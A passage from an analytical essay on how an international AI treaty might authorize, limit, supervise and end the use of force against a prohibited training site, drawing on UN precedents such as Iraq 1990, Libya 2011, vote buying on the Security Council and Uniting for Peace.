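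The Iraq war made Security Council members even more careful. Byers notes that they worded a resolution of May 2003 very tightly so that it would not approve the invasion after the fact. When the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, it cited Article 41 and so excluded force. This was a sensible precaution, since American officials had argued in 1998 that a resolution on Kosovo allowed NATO to use force simply because it invoked Chapter VII. Russia had voted for that resolution on the understanding that it did not allow force.

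A sunset clause, which ends a permission on a set date unless the body renews it, also changes who can use a veto. An open-ended permission gives each permanent member a reverse veto over ending it. If fourteen members had wanted to withdraw Resolution 678 in 2002, the United States or Britain could have blocked them. With an end date, the states using force need a new vote to continue, and any permanent member can veto the renewal. Lobel and Ratner, following the lawyer David Caron, suggest that the Council could instead write a voting rule into the mandate that prevents one member from keeping it in force. Unlike a sunset clause, this would not let an ally of the suspect end an operation early, but the permanent members would have to agree to the rule beforehand.

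A mandate can end on a fixed date or when it has achieved its purpose, as in Haiti. The second seems more logical, but someone must then determine that the purpose has been achieved, and a state that wants to continue can dispute or veto that finding. A fixed date requires no finding. A careful drafter would therefore include both, with the permission ending at whichever comes first.

Tight wording doesn't always prevent disputes over whether a force has exceeded its mandate. In Somalia, the Council set an end date and put a UN commander in charge, but an independent commission still accused the force of overstepping its mandate. The 2011 mandate for Libya stated its purpose, protecting civilians, and the operation drew the same complaint.

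### One sentence, written twice

Suppose the Council has decided to act against the mountain site and adopts a sentence modelled on Resolution 678:

> The Council authorizes member states to use all necessary means to uphold the AI treaty and all subsequent relevant decisions and to restore international security in the region, unless the government ends all prohibited AI activity by 1 March 2027.

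A tighter version might read:

> If the fact-finder reports after 1 March 2027 that the facility at the coordinates in the annex is still training a prohibited model, the Council authorizes the states named in the annex to disable or remove the AI chips at that facility. These states may use force only if cutting the facility's power and data links has failed or would clearly fail, and they must report each use of force within 24 hours. This authorization ends when the fact-finder certifies that the chips no longer work or on 30 May 2027, whichever comes first. After it ends, no breach of any obligation revives it.

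The second sentence can list the permitted methods because its target is one building. Resolution 678 could hardly have listed the methods for a war between armies.

Suppose the government misses the deadline but gives up its chips in April 2027, and the fact-finder certifies that they no longer work. Under the tight sentence, the permission ends that day. Under the loose one, the permission took effect when the deadline passed and would still be in force in March 2028.

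| Event by March 2028 | Loose sentence | Tight sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The government turns inspectors away from another site | Any member state could claim a right to use force "to uphold the AI treaty" | No force |
| A rival's intelligence service reports a second hidden data centre | The rival could bomb it on its own judgement | No force without a new vote |
| The treaty's members lower the training limit, and a university in the country exceeds it | The new limit is arguably a "subsequent relevant decision" | No force |
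| The engineers start again in a neighbouring country | The neighbour is arguably in "the region" | No force |

The loose sentence would give a government little reason to surrender its chips, since doing so would not remove the threat. The tight sentence makes clear how the government can remove it.

The tight wording could also fail badly. If the second data centre is real and its training run has three weeks left, the states in the annex would need a new mandate to act against it, and the government might have planned on that. The government could also move the chips out of the first building before the deadline. Drafters could cover a move by letting the permission follow the listed chips to any site in the country where the fact-finder finds them, but this wouldn't cover a second project with different chips. Ninety days should outlast most training runs, but a government could stop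 work and wait.

A loose mandate avoids these gaps only by letting each member decide what counts as a violation. Making new mandates quick to adopt would be safer. The treaty could contain the tight sentence as a template, with blanks for the site, the dates and the states allowed to act. To authorize action against a second data centre, the council would only have to fill in the blanks, because members would have agreed on the rest years earlier.

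## Supervising the action and ending it

Once a council has authorized action against the mountain site, armed forces that it does not command will carry out the operation, and they may go further than the council intended. Diplomats call this mandate creep. Their usual example is Libya in 2011, where the Security Council authorized states to protect civilians and the operation ended seven months later with the country's ruler dead.

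### The terms for Libya

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi spread across Libya in February 2011, and his forces shot at the crowds. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and some of his children, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March his army was nearing Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

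The United Nations record of that meeting includes the resolution's full text. Paragraph 4 authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form" anywhere in Libya. Members who had voted for the resolution stressed that its only aim was to protect civilians. Brazil doubted that force would protect them and feared "causing more harm than good to the very same civilians".

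The Council arranged little supervision. States had to notify the Secretary-General and tell him immediately what measures they took, and he had to report to the Council within seven days and then every month. States also had to supply a concept of operations (an outline of the military plan) for the no-fly zone, but not for strikes on the ground. Nobody had the job of checking whether a particular strike protected anyone. The Council said it was ready to suspend or lift its measures at any time, depending on "compliance by the Libyan authorities", but it set no end date and no test for the states doing the bombing.

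### From Benghazi to Sirte

French aircraft struck government forces near Benghazi on 19 March, and by the next day Gaddafi's troops had retreated about 40 miles. In a 2016 report, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that if the urgent aim was to protect people in Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours. NATO took command on 31 March and continued the operation until the end of October.

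Two statements from 14 April 2011 gave different conditions for ending NATO's operation in Libya. NATO's foreign ministers, meeting in Berlin, said it would continue until Gaddafi's forces stopped attacking civilians, returned to their bases and let aid through. Gaddafi could have met those conditions and stayed in office. In a newspaper article the same day, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove him by force, but that NATO had to continue operations as long as he was in power.

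NATO repeatedly bombed Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli. On 30 April it hit a house where, according to the Libyan government, one of Gaddafi's sons died. NATO said that it was attacking command centres and did not target individuals. The resolution can be read to allow such attacks, since the army shelling the city of Misrata was acting on orders, and destroying a headquarters may protect more people than destroying one gun. But the head of state ultimately gives the orders, so it is not obvious why this argument would not also justify attacking him.

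Some governments also helped the rebels directly. France dropped weapons to them in the western mountains, and Qatar's chief of staff said that October that hundreds of Qatari soldiers had been on the ground. Lawyers could defend the weapons because paragraph 4 applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo, which American officials read as permission to arm people who were protecting themselves. They could defend the soldiers because a few hundred advisers are not an occupation force. Helping rebels who were on the attack is much harder to defend. In September and October NATO bombed government troops in Gaddafi's home town, Sirte, while rebels besieged it. The civilians in most danger there may well have been the ones under rebel fire.

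The Council had also demanded an immediate ceasefire. On 10 April South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, said that Gaddafi had accepted a peace plan from the African Union. The rebels rejected it the next day because it left him in power. At the end of the month Gaddafi offered a ceasefire himself, but NATO dismissed the offer because his forces were still attacking civilians. NATO had reason to distrust him, since his government had announced a ceasefire the day after Resolution 1973 passed and kept fighting. Still, the coalition could have paused for a few days to test one of these offers, but it chose not to.

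*The Legality of the NATO Bombing in Libya* (Ulfstein and Christiansen 2013) concludes that NATO's actions to protect civilians were clearly within the mandate, while operations aimed at overthrowing the regime were an illegal use of force. This distinction is persuasive for the campaign as a whole but hard to apply to single strikes, because bombing an ammunition depot both protects the next town and helps the rebels reach Tripoli.

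### Whether civilians could be safe under Gaddafi

The best defence of the operation is that its two aims could not be separated. Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces in 2011, told the Foreign Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*) that one aim "morphed almost ineluctably into the other" as people realized that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Gaddafi.

The committee was not convinced and accused the government of taking Gaddafi's threats at face value and relying on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence". The government replied that Gaddafi had the means and motivation to carry out his threats and that its actions had "undoubtedly" saved lives, according to the Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*. It also said that its thinking had turned to regime change only in June 2011, as Wired-Gov's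 *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* reports. Cameron had signed the article with Obama and Sarkozy two months earlier.

Other defenders pointed to the result, including Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, and James Stavridis, its top military commander, who in 2012 called Libya a model intervention. But the political scientist Alan Kuperman has estimated that the intervention made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. Nobody can know what would have happened in Benghazi without the intervention, so his figures depend on an assumption about it.

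Richards may well have been right about Gaddafi. If so, the coalition needed permission to remove a government but had permission only to protect civilians. It had reason not to ask for more, because Russia and China had barely tolerated the narrower text. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, said in December 2011 that NATO had stayed strictly within the mandate, but the Council had given him no investigators of his own to check the coalition's reports.

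Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October. A week later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2016 (2011)*, which ended the permission on 31 October. Libya's interim government had asked for a delay, as Besheer (2011) reports in *UN Security Council Ends NATO Mission in Libya*. The vote is weak evidence that the Council can end an action against the wishes of the states carrying it out, because NATO had already made a preliminary decision to stop on that date. Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed an attempt to end the bombing in June, even if most members had supported it.

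### What Libya did to later votes

On 4 October 2011, while NATO was still bombing Sirte in Libya, Russia and China vetoed the first draft resolution on Syria. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011) summarizes the debate. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from Libya, where a demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade. China's ambassador spoke of sovereignty and non-interference and, in the summary, did not mention Libya. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the comparison a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Syria.

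The sponsors had lost some support over Libya. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 but now abstained, complaining that states had gone far beyond the Council's mandates. It also said the sponsors had refused to include language against military intervention.

In February 2012 the sponsors tried again with a draft stating that nothing in it authorized force. This time South Africa and India, which had both abstained in October, voted in favour. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012) records that Russia and China vetoed the text and the other thirteen members supported it. The assurance seems to have won over governments worried about another Libya, but Russia and China had further objections. The draft backed an Arab League plan under which President Assad would hand power to his deputy, so Russia could still call it regime change.

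IDSA's *Reading the Veto on Syria* points out that Russia and China had also vetoed drafts together before the Libya intervention, on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. Russia sold weapons to Syria and had a naval facility there. The Libya intervention probably made the Syrian vetoes easier to defend but was not their main cause.

The Council also continued to authorize force after Libya. It did so unanimously for Mali in 2012, and for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic in 2013. Russia and China abstained when it authorized a mission against Haiti's gangs in 2023 and a stabilization force for Gaza in 2025. But none of these forces was meant to fight a recognized government that objected. Libya is the only case in which the Council has authorized force against such a government to protect its own people. The supposed consensus for doing so, which Libya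 is said to have destroyed, was that single vote, with five abstentions. The lack of a stronger precedent is discouraging for the mountain site, where the recognized government would also object.

### Responsibility while protecting

Brazil tried to repair the damage. In September 2011, President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly that people talked a lot about the responsibility to protect but little about "responsibility in protecting". GPPi's *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013) recounts that young diplomats quickly drafted a concept paper, which Brazil presented to the Security Council on 9 November under the name "responsibility while protecting".

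The proposal accepted that force was sometimes necessary. States would first have to exhaust peaceful means and then obtain an authorization that limited the operation and its duration, according to a Brazilian government summary. They could not cause more harm than they had come to prevent. The Council would also set up better procedures to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions, and would hold those states accountable.

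The United States and several European governments were unenthusiastic about the idea, partly because it sounded like a rebuke to NATO. They objected mainly to making outsiders exhaust every peaceful means before using force, because a government could keep negotiating while it killed people. Brazil later explained that it had not meant a strict chronology. Critics also doubted that anyone could guarantee in advance that force would do less harm than it prevented, and worried that monitoring would lead to a committee running the war. Stuenkel (2013), in *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur*, sees the initiative as an emerging power's attempt to set the agenda, which was bound to cause friction.

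*The Responsibility to Protect and the Responsibility While Protecting* objects that Brazil mixed the legal rules on when states may use force with those on how they must fight. Lawyers keep these separate so that soldiers on both sides have the same duties, whichever side had the right to go to war. An AI mandate could respect the distinction by leaving war crimes to courts and having its supervisors judge only whether an operation was still within its purpose.

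The Council never adopted Brazil's proposal. The objection to requiring that peaceful means be exhausted first is even stronger for AI, because a training run may have only three weeks left. But the objection to monitoring is weaker, since supervisors can examine what an attacker has done without approving each target beforehand.

### Reports and pauses

In Libya, the states that did the bombing also supplied the reports on it. A UN commission of inquiry documented 60 civilian deaths in five NATO strikes, but published its findings in March 2012, months after the operation ended.

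States acting against a data centre would still have to report first, because only they would know exactly what they had tried to hit. Besides the 24-hour reports that the tight mandate requires, they could give the independent fact-finder a sealed plan before the operation. The fact-finder would compare the plan and the reports with satellite images. It would then tell every council member whether the attackers had stayed within the mandate and whether training could still be going on. Sealing the plan would prevent a council member friendly to the suspect from warning it.

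Somebody should also be able to suspend the operation, but a requirement to approve each strike can be dangerous. In Bosnia, NATO aircraft needed the consent of UN officials to attack, an arrangement known as the dual key. When Bosnian Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica in July 1995, UN commanders turned down or delayed the Dutch peacekeepers' requests for air support. Aircraft attacked only on the day the town fell, and the Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Later that month the UN gave its power of consent to a military commander, and NATO began a sustained air campaign at the end of August.

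An AI treaty could instead let the fact-finder order a 72-hour pause in an operation that had already begun, but only on listed grounds. One ground would be that the attackers had hit something outside the mandate. Another would be that the government had offered to admit inspectors. That offer would count only if the site's power was off, and the pause would end if the power came back on. Without this condition, a government could make a false offer and gain three days, a seventh of a three-week training run. Even with it, the government's engineers would have time to remove a copy of the model from the site.

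### Stopping at the data centre

The tight mandate for the mountain site ends once the fact-finder certifies that the chips no longer work. It could also end if the chips were taken abroad under supervision. If it also required proof that no copy of the model survives and that the government has given up its ambitions, the operation might never end, because nobody could prove either, just as Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its anthrax. Inspections and a chip embargo would have to deal with any remaining copies or ambitions. That leaves a real risk, because the engineers could resume from a saved copy if they found enough chips elsewhere.

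A government should also be able to pass the completion test while staying in office. Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear weapons program in return for better relations with the West. Days after the bombing of Libya began in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the agreement had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. A government asked to surrender its AI chips would reason the same way if it expected the other states to overthrow it afterwards.

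Restricting the targets is difficult because aircraft attacking a defended building in the mountains might first have to destroy radars, missile batteries and perhaps an airfield, all of which also protect the government. The mandate could allow strikes on air defences that threaten the aircraft, but only until the last aircraft has left. It could also forbid the participants to attack political leaders or national command centres, arm the government's opponents, or require the government to leave power before the action ends.

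If the government rebuilds the project twice, somebody will argue, as Richards did about Gaddafi, that the world cannot be safe while that government remains in power. That might be true, but the states that believe it should have to present their evidence and ask for a separate mandate, which the council would probably refuse. The likely result is a series of operations against the same project, with some chance that one of them comes too late.

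### Taking permission back

Any permanent member can veto the termination of an open-ended mandate or the renewal of one with a sunset clause. Lobel and Ratner suggest instead writing a voting rule into the mandate, which could let a majority end the permission. Suppose the five honest governments from the earlier example have authorized an operation, and their error rates are the same as before. The table compares three rules for ending it.

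| Rule | Operation ends when the danger is over | Operation ends while the danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ends only if all five agree to end it | 59% | 0.03% |
| Ends if three of five ask | 99% | 6% |
| Ends unless all five renew it | 99.999% | 67% |

If one of the five leads the operation and always wants to continue, the operation never ends under the first rule, but the middle rule still works 95 percent of the time. If one is the suspect's ally and always wants to stop, the operation always ends at the first renewal under the last rule. Under the middle rule, the ally raises the chance of stopping too early from 6 to 18 percent.

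Drafters of an AI treaty could adopt the middle rule. A Security Council resolution might state that the authorization lapses on the day nine members write to the Council's president asking for it to end. Permanent members could not veto the ending because there would be no vote, though one that planned to lead the operation might reject the condition.

The letter would end only the legal permission, and a government could keep bombing without that permission. MIRI's draft treaty offers some leverage, because its parties promise not to retaliate against a state that takes Protective Actions. If that promise ended with the permission, a state that kept attacking would lose its protection from retaliation.

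## Keeping the authorizing body from being captured

Voting rules work as designed only if members vote on their own judgement. An authorizing body is captured when the states or firms it should restrain gain control of it or use it for private ends. A strong state can pay or threaten other members to vote its way. Leaders can protect one another because any of them may be accused next. AI companies can shape the rules they will have to obey.

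### Paying for votes

On 22 November 1990, a week before the Security Council voted on Resolution 678, US Secretary of State James Baker flew to Yemen, which held one of the Council's elected seats. *Baker Twists Arms of Yemen, Colombia and Malaysia* (Baker, 1995), an excerpt from a memoir, recounts that he warned Yemen's president that the country was risking $70 million a year in American aid. Yemen still voted against the resolution, and Washington cut nearly all of the aid. An American official called it "the most expensive vote you'll ever take", according to *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* (Paul, 1991), an interview with Yemen's UN ambassador. The ambassador also said that 900,000 Yemeni workers had come home from Saudi Arabia. By Baker's account, Saudi Arabia had begun expelling them before the vote, so the expulsions were a reprisal for Yemen's general stance on the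 crisis.

Malaysia's foreign minister flew thirty hours to meet Baker at Los Angeles airport, and said he hoped the matter would not affect relations between the two countries. Baker replied that the vote "should be important to you", and Malaysia voted yes. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006), in *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, repeat reports that the United States also promised financial help to Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Zaire, all of which voted yes. But Iraq had plainly invaded a small neighbour, and some of these governments might have supported the resolution without pressure or promises.

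*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) tests whether such deals are common, using data on aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. It compares each country's aid during its two-year Council term with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. American aid rose by 59 percent during membership, though that estimate is only weakly significant. More convincing evidence comes from ranking the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members got no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170 percent more in the busiest third, or about $45 million a year for a typical country.

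The timing also fits. Aid was normal in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, and fell back soon after the term ended. That makes two innocent explanations less likely. If a seat drew attention to a country's poverty, the aid should have continued after the term. If growing influence won a country both the seat and the aid, the aid should not have depended on whether a crisis broke out during its term.

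The International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has the most votes, seems to have treated Council members well too. Using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that Council membership made a country about 20 percent more likely to get an IMF program, though its loans were no larger. In a later paper, *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, they examined up to 314 IMF arrangements and found that Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions.

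These studies looked at whether a country was on the Council, not how it voted. For *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected the votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Elected members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received 42 percent more American aid and 51 percent more in IMF loans than they would have off the Council. Those that disagreed even once got no significant increase in either. Friendly governments tended to get American aid directly, while less friendly ones got money from the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice it.

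None of this proves that money changed a vote. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and, as Kuziemko and Werker point out, sponsors usually know the members' views before they call a vote. A new government in a poor country might also move closer to Washington for its own reasons, then vote with the United States and receive more aid. Dreher, Lang and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing countries that vote alike in the General Assembly, but admit they cannot rule it out. All these studies focus on American influence, so they don't show how often China or Russia does the same.

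Still, the sums are small enough to worry the drafters of an AI treaty. The $45 million is worth about $90 million in today's money. To stop a nine-vote decision in a council of fifteen, a suspect would have to keep seven members from voting yes, which at that rate would cost about $630 million. That is slightly more than the value of the chips in a 16,000-chip cluster, and a leading AI power would be protecting much more than one cluster. It could also offer chips or access to its models, which would not appear in any aid statistics.

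### Leaders judging one of their own

Even without being bribed, the African Union's heads of state share an interest in avoiding a precedent that could be used against any of them, which helps explain why they backed down over Burundi.

African Union leaders are much tougher on people who overthrow presidents than on sitting presidents. The AU suspended Mali, Guinea and Sudan in 2021 and Burkina Faso in January 2022, after soldiers seized power. It did not suspend Burundi during the killings of 2015. In October 2013, while Kenya's president faced charges at the International Criminal Court, the leaders declared that no international court should try a serving African head of state. Their complaint was reasonable, since every case before that court then concerned Africans. But the protocol they adopted in 2014 to give an African court power over such crimes also granted immunity to serving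 heads of state and senior officials.

Governments with large AI projects could form a similar club. They might deal firmly with any newcomer but overlook one another's violations, because each expects to need the same favour. A treaty body open to every country would be less vulnerable to this.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would judge violations while their companies ran the leading projects. Their rivalry offers some protection, because each would like to catch the other cheating. But both would gain from keeping third countries out. They could approve each other's training runs and refuse India's, and India would have no vote on the decision.

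Many governments already fear something like this. Developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind during the Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, according to the Stimson Center, which warns that imbalances of power will deepen if a few wealthy nations keep the most advanced AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them reason to be suspicious. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have them.

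If a ban on superintelligence bound the United States and China as tightly as everyone else, the two-power council would have no superintelligence to hoard. But the two countries would still own the best existing models and most of the chips, and could decide who else might use them. Guaranteeing all members access to safe models would make the arrangement look less like a cartel.

### Companies that ask for strict rules

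The economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales were supported both by Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and by bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. Critics of AI companies that ask for regulation suspect them of making moral arguments for rules that would benefit their business.

In 2026 most of this suspicion fell on Anthropic. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) argues that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that when Amodei renewed his call for federal rules at the end of November, few people outside the company welcomed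 it.

A more specific dispute had begun in July over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would hurt its Chinese competitors. Amodei answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to The State of AI, a news site. His answer does not necessarily rule out support for milder restrictions. The letter's backers had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models.

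In November, safety advocates made the charge as well. On the 18th, shortly before Anthropic's stock offering, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They are unlikely to agree on what the regulation should be instead, since they include both Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster.

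The complaint about pledges has a clear basis, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The complaint about lobbying is harder to assess, because the three-sentence statement names no law. Anthropic's best reply is that its published proposal would exempt most start-ups and put the heaviest duties on Anthropic and a few large rivals. But a duty that falls on every large company can still help the one best prepared to meet it. Some signatories also compete with Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

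People can support the same rule for different reasons, as Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers did, so their motives do not show whether the rule is good. A better test is whether the rule applies where the danger is. A training limit that covers Anthropic's largest runs passes this test, but a costly licence for every small model would not.

An international body would face the same problem through its staff, because many of the experts it hired from AI companies would probably still own shares in them.

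### Testing the safeguards

The most obvious protection is recusal, which bars the accused state from voting. The African Union's Peace and Security Council already has such a rule: a member that is party to a situation may be heard but must then withdraw. Burundi held a seat when the council considered sending troops there, so the rule should have kept it out of the decision, but the other members still gave way. Recusal does not stop friendly states from protecting the accused, and it would not have affected the pressure on Yemen, which was not accused. It also makes a council of two less fair, because if China is the suspect and withdraws, the United States becomes the only judge of its main rival. Recusal needs a body large enough to decide fairly after both the accuser and the accused withdraw.

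Rotating the seats does little to prevent vote buying, because a buyer who knows the members in advance has plenty of time to approach them. The Security Council's elected seats rotate, yet Kuziemko and Werker found that aid to a country began to rise in the year it won a seat.

Drawing the members at random after a case arises would make votes much harder to buy. Suppose the treaty has 100 eligible members, and a panel of nine decides by majority. With fixed seats, a buyer needs five governments. With a random draw, even a buyer who controls 20 of the 100 has only a 1.5 percent chance of getting a majority:

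[C(20,5) × C(80,4) + C(20,6) × C(80,3) + … + C(20,9)] / C(100,9) ≈ 0.015

Here C(20,5) is the number of ways to choose five governments from the 20 under the buyer's control, and the other terms work the same way. The protection is weaker against a great power with many dependents, whose chance rises to 26 percent if it controls 40 governments. A random draw would not have helped in Burundi's case, because the presidents drawn would still have had reason to protect a fellow president. Judges or scientists serving a single fixed term would have less reason to protect a colleague, though their governments might still pressure them. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to let nine people chosen by lot authorize an attack on it. Such a panel would be better suited to deciding whether the trigger has been met, or whether an inspection should go ahead.

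Requiring a supermajority drawn from several regions would force anyone buying votes to do so in more places, but the rule's effect depends on how it counts regions. In the UN Security Council's vote on Resolution 678, each of the UN's five regional groups supplied at least one yes vote, so a rule requiring some support from each region would not have changed the outcome. A rule requiring a majority within each group would have blocked the resolution. Of the three Asian members, only Malaysia voted yes, while Yemen voted no and China abstained. The two Latin American members, Colombia and Cuba, split. This stricter rule would have prevented some vote buying, but it would also have denied Kuwait's defenders their authorization.

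Supermajority rules also make it cheaper to buy inaction. If a council of fifteen needs twelve votes to act instead of nine, a suspect can block action by winning over four members instead of seven. At $90 million each, the cost falls from $630 million to $360 million. A high threshold is therefore better reserved for strikes than used for inspections or a pause in chip deliveries.

Outside audits work best against influence that leaves records. Auditors could require members to disclose aid, loans and chip deals involving any party to a case, from two years before the vote to two years after it. A register of direct aid alone would miss much of the money, since Dreher and colleagues found that less friendly governments received their rewards through the IMF and the World Bank. Auditors could also check the staff's shareholdings and publish companies' contacts with the people who set the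 thresholds. In the open-weights dispute, records of those contacts would have let outsiders compare Amodei's denial with what Anthropic had asked officials to do.

Audits also help when local governments shield their industries. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed local officials. But those inspectors answered to a government that wanted the truth. No auditor could bypass the two founders of MIRI's council unless the treaty gave it access that neither could refuse.

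Publishing reasons makes it harder to protect a friend without explanation, but does not prevent it. The African Union published its decision on Burundi and faced few consequences. Publishing each member's vote also lets anyone who buys a vote check that it was cast as agreed. The Security Council votes openly, so Washington knew that Yemen had refused. A secret ballot would have protected Yemen, but it would also let a president shield an ally without anyone knowing. The Court of Justice of the European Union avoids part of this problem by publishing a single reasoned judgment without revealing how each judge voted. An AI panel could do the same when it decides whether a trigger has been met. Governments voting on whether to use force should probably have to vote in public, because their own citizens may have to fight.

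## Acting when the authorizing body is blocked

Suppose the fact-finder has confirmed the training run at the mountain site and most of the Security Council wants to act, but a permanent member vetoes the resolution. The governments that wanted to act still have options, ranging from the most collective, a vote of all 193 UN members, to the least collective, an attack by a single state on its own judgement.

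### The General Assembly

By the autumn of 1950 the Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council and was vetoing resolutions on Korea. Western governments responded by moving such questions to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), which passed by 52 votes to 5, requires the Assembly to take up a case immediately if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from doing its job. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours. Global Issues' *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine* (2022) explained that permanent members cannot veto the Council's request for a session because it counts as procedural.

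The resolution lets the Assembly recommend measures including force, but it mentions force only "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression". It leaves out the Charter's third category, a threat to the peace, and a training run that has harmed nobody is at most a threat. Under the resolution, the Assembly could therefore recommend a chip embargo against the government that owns the mountain site, but not an air strike.

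No state has to follow a General Assembly recommendation. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, notes that the International Court of Justice has told the Assembly to refer matters that need coercive action back to the Security Council. The Assembly also needs the host state's consent to send troops abroad. According to United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024), the 1950 resolution of that name gave the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter. Many lawyers therefore doubt that an Assembly vote could legalize a strike that would otherwise break Article 2(4) of the Charter.

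The Assembly came closest to authorizing a war in the case of Korea. On 1 February 1951, 63 days after a Soviet veto, it found by 44 votes to 7, with nine abstentions, that China had engaged in aggression there, and it called on all states to keep helping the UN forces. *Korea Peninsula (1950–1951)* (United Nations University, 2024) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the Assembly was recommending force itself or only endorsing the Council's earlier recommendation. That May, the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. A committee gathered information on what each state was doing to apply the embargo and reported on whether it worked (United Nations University, 2024). This embargo is probably the best precedent for a chip embargo that the Council has refused to order.

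The procedure worked well at Suez in 1956. After Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, Britain and France vetoed two draft Security Council resolutions. Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013) records that the Council then referred the crisis to the General Assembly over their objections. Within a week the Assembly had called for a ceasefire and created the UN Emergency Force, the first armed UN peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to admit. British and French troops had left by Christmas. But the United States had also withheld financial help while the pound was falling, and this probably did more than the vote to change Britain's mind. During the same days, the Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary. No country had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union, and its troops stayed.

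On 2 March 2022, five days after Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution on Ukraine, the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion as aggression and demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and Gaston notes that the Assembly was still calling for a ceasefire on the fourth anniversary of the invasion.

Five days is quick enough to respond to a three-week training run. A recommendation might also achieve more against an AI project than it did against an army, because only a handful of countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. If those countries complied, it would hardly matter that the vote was not binding, unless the project already had its chips or one of those countries was the suspect.

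### Approval after the fact

A regional organization can act first and seek the Security Council's approval later. By August 1990 rebels had overrun most of Liberia and were fighting over the capital, Monrovia. The Council had not taken up the war. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, acted on its own authority and landed a Nigerian-led force on 24 August. President Samuel Doe had asked for help, but he controlled little of the country by then, and the main rebel leader, Charles Taylor, opposed the force.

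The Council's president commended ECOWAS in a statement the following January. In November 1992, almost 27 months after the landing, the Council imposed an arms embargo on Liberia and again praised the bloc's efforts. It never declared the intervention lawful, and lawyers still argue over whether praise amounts to authorization.

ECOWAS got this approval because no permanent member cared enough to prevent it. At the mountain site, a government that vetoed the operation beforehand could also veto a resolution approving it afterwards. Later approval therefore helps when the Council is slow or inattentive, but very little when a permanent member is protecting the suspect.

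### Illegal but legitimate

When Serbian forces were attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority, Russia and China made clear that they would oppose any UN Security Council resolution authorizing force. NATO did not ask for one, and bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999. Two days into the campaign, the Council rejected a Russian proposal to demand an end to the bombing, by 12 votes to 3. In June the Council authorized a peacekeeping force for Kosovo, accepting the outcome of the bombing without approving the bombing itself.

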